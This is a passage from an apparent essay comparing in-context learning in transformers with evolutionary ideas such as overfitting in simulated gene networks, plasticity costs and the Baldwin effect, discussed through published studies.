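In labeling tasks, the loss also has an unexpected connection to the long-term growth of a lineage, which depends on the geometric mean of its growth factors. If a network gives the right answers probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, its average loss *L̄* satisfies

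$$e^{-\bar L} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{1/n}.$$

Minimizing the loss maximizes the geometric mean of the probabilities the network assigns to the correct tokens. Three probabilities of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.68 but a geometric mean of 0.29, so one confident mistake lowers the mean sharply, as one disastrous generation lowers a lineage's long-run growth. Unlike an extinct lineage, a network can recover from such a mistake.

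Biologists disagree about how much such parallels explain. *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* builds a general theory by treating fitness as the counterpart of the loss function. *Evolution is driven by natural autoencoding* argues instead that evolution neither computes fitness nor optimizes anything, and that whatever works simply persists. *Natural Induction* points out that if following a slope were enough to count as adapting, a ball rolling down a hill would be adapting too. A shared equation is weak support for the comparison with ICL. The equation describes how a system improves, but the statistics of the environment determine whether the improvement would be learning or memorizing.

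### Overfitting in evolving gene networks

Some researchers have drawn more specific predictions from learning theory. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that learning theory may help explain evolvability, a population's capacity to produce useful new variants. *Evolutionary Connectionism* compares learning to changes in the interactions between genes, where selection strengthens useful correlations in the same way as a form of reinforcement learning.

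*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) tested whether evolution can overfit, that is, fit past cases so closely that it does worse on new ones. The researchers simulated networks of genes that regulate one another and turn an embryonic pattern into an adult one. Selection alternated among three insect-like body plans from a family of eight, all built from the same parts. They then measured how readily the evolved networks produced the whole family.

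When the target changed every 20,000 generations, the networks kept getting better at producing the three past targets. Their fit to the whole family improved at first and then got worse. Random noise in the targets delayed the decline. A fitness penalty for strong connections prevented it, and a penalty that favored fewer connections led to networks that produced all eight body plans.

This closely resembles the fading of ICL, and the remedy is similar. Kouvaris and colleagues penalized strong connections, much as weight decay penalizes large weights. In the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, moderate weight decay preserved ICL. In both cases, too strong a penalty kept the system from learning much.

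The networks failed differently when the target changed every two generations. They settled on one compromise body plan that combined the most common features and matched none of the three targets. The transformers in the sine task probably did something similar when they first learned an average wave.

But no animal in these simulations learned during its life. The new body plans came from variation between generations, so the experiment is evidence that evolution and training can overfit in similar ways, not that ICL corresponds to learning in animals. *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) likewise distinguishes genetic solutions tuned to past challenges from general ones, which can be entirely innate.

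### What a network pays to keep in-context learning

Mery and Kawecki's fast-learning flies competed poorly as larvae and lived shorter lives. A transformer has no obvious equivalent of these drawbacks, because it performs essentially the same calculations whichever strategy its weights encode. Ku and colleagues suggest the negligible resources needed to maintain in-context learning as one possible reason their networks still relied on it when labels never changed and the context was always correct.

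The contrast with animals may be smaller than it seems, since biologists have rarely found that plasticity greatly reduces fitness. The models in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* suggest that differences in the organisms' general condition can mask such reductions. Selection may also have already eliminated the forms of plasticity that reduce fitness most, leaving researchers to measure those that reduce it less.

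A small penalty can decide between two strategies that work almost equally well. In the simulations of *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, a cost parameter of 0.05 was enough to push learned behavior toward becoming innate, on a scale where 1 removed the incentive for the learning under study. In transformers, the closest equivalent is the competition between the two strategies for first-layer attention heads.

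### Gathering variants and rewiring circuits

Waddington's selection combined genetic variants that were already scattered among his flies. A single network has no population of variants to draw on, so it has to change its own weights. Singh and colleagues found that their two-layer network switched from in-context learning (ICL) to context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) by reusing its second layer and changing the role of its first-layer heads. They also found that a network with only one layer could learn CIWL. The two-layer network still used both layers for it, perhaps because the components it shares with ICL were already there.

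The results also differ in what happened to the original response. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV* questions whether Waddington showed that plasticity itself had declined, because he compared only two environments. Selection could have made the missing vein more likely at every temperature without changing how strongly the flies responded to heat.

The flies no longer needed the heat but may still have responded to it. The transformers stopped responding to how images and labels were paired, but they still needed the right label to appear in the context.

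### Does early in-context learning speed up memorizing?

If training has an equivalent of the Baldwin effect, the early appearance of in-context learning (ICL) should help a network develop in-weights learning (IWL). Ku and colleagues did not test this, but they propose it as a question for future research, particularly for complex tasks.

The circuit evidence gives little support to the idea that ICL helps CIWL form. Singh and colleagues found instead that the slow development of CIWL made ICL easier to acquire. When they blocked ICL, CIWL formed at about its usual speed, and it briefly got worse while ICL was forming. This looks more like the hiding effect, in which learning reduces the pressure to improve innate behavior.

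Paenke and colleagues derived a condition for animals that suggests why. Learning speeds up the evolution of an innate response only if it brings a larger proportional gain to animals whose genes are already better. By analogy, ICL would have to help more as the network stored more in order to speed up storage in the weights. On Omniglot, ICL works even for characters the network has never seen, so it helps most where the network has stored least.

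Omniglot is also poorly suited to testing for a Baldwin effect, because a network can memorize one label at a time and benefit from each. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, partial solutions were worthless without learning. A fairer test would use questions that each require several stored facts, with a context that could supply some of the facts the network hasn't memorized yet. If in-context learning helps the network memorize, blocking it should delay memorization.

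In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulated evolution and learning together. They trained each network briefly by gradient descent before measuring its fitness, but its offspring inherited the weights from before that training, with random changes. After 4,000 generations, networks needed 148 rounds of training to learn a set of associations between items and their attributes, while networks that had not evolved needed 1,597.

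However, the evolved networks did not become good at the task without training. In a second task, they kept a pole balanced for about five time steps out of 1,000, no better than an untrained network. The faster training shows that evolution improved the networks' ability to learn. Midler and Vazquez interpret this as support for the Baldwin effect, but it doesn't show that learning sped up the evolution of innate behavior, which is the part of the effect that would correspond to ICL speeding up IWL.

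### Whether training resembles evolution or a lifetime

Critics have also questioned whether training should be compared to evolution at all. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* instead compares training to learning within a lifetime, the genome to the code that programmers write, and evolution to the engineers. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, defends the same pairing as Ku and colleagues, in which training is like evolution and using the finished network is like learning during a life.

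Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to using human evolution to predict a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Pope argues that animals go through billions of steps of learning in their lives but lose the results when they die, and that selection then changes the balance of traits only slightly. The comparison between ICL and animal learning doesn't depend on the forecast Pope disputes. Transformers also lose what they work out from each context, though the scale is far smaller, with only two to eight labeled examples per context in the Omniglot experiments.

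Some experimental evidence supports comparing training to a lifetime. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* gave people and transformers similar sequences of items and labels, like foreign words and their translations, and found that the distribution of the training data affected both groups' learning strategies in similar ways. The people adapted within their own lives, without genetic change, so this sensitivity to data can't be specific to evolution. It could arise in any learner that can either store an answer over many trials or read it from the examples at hand.
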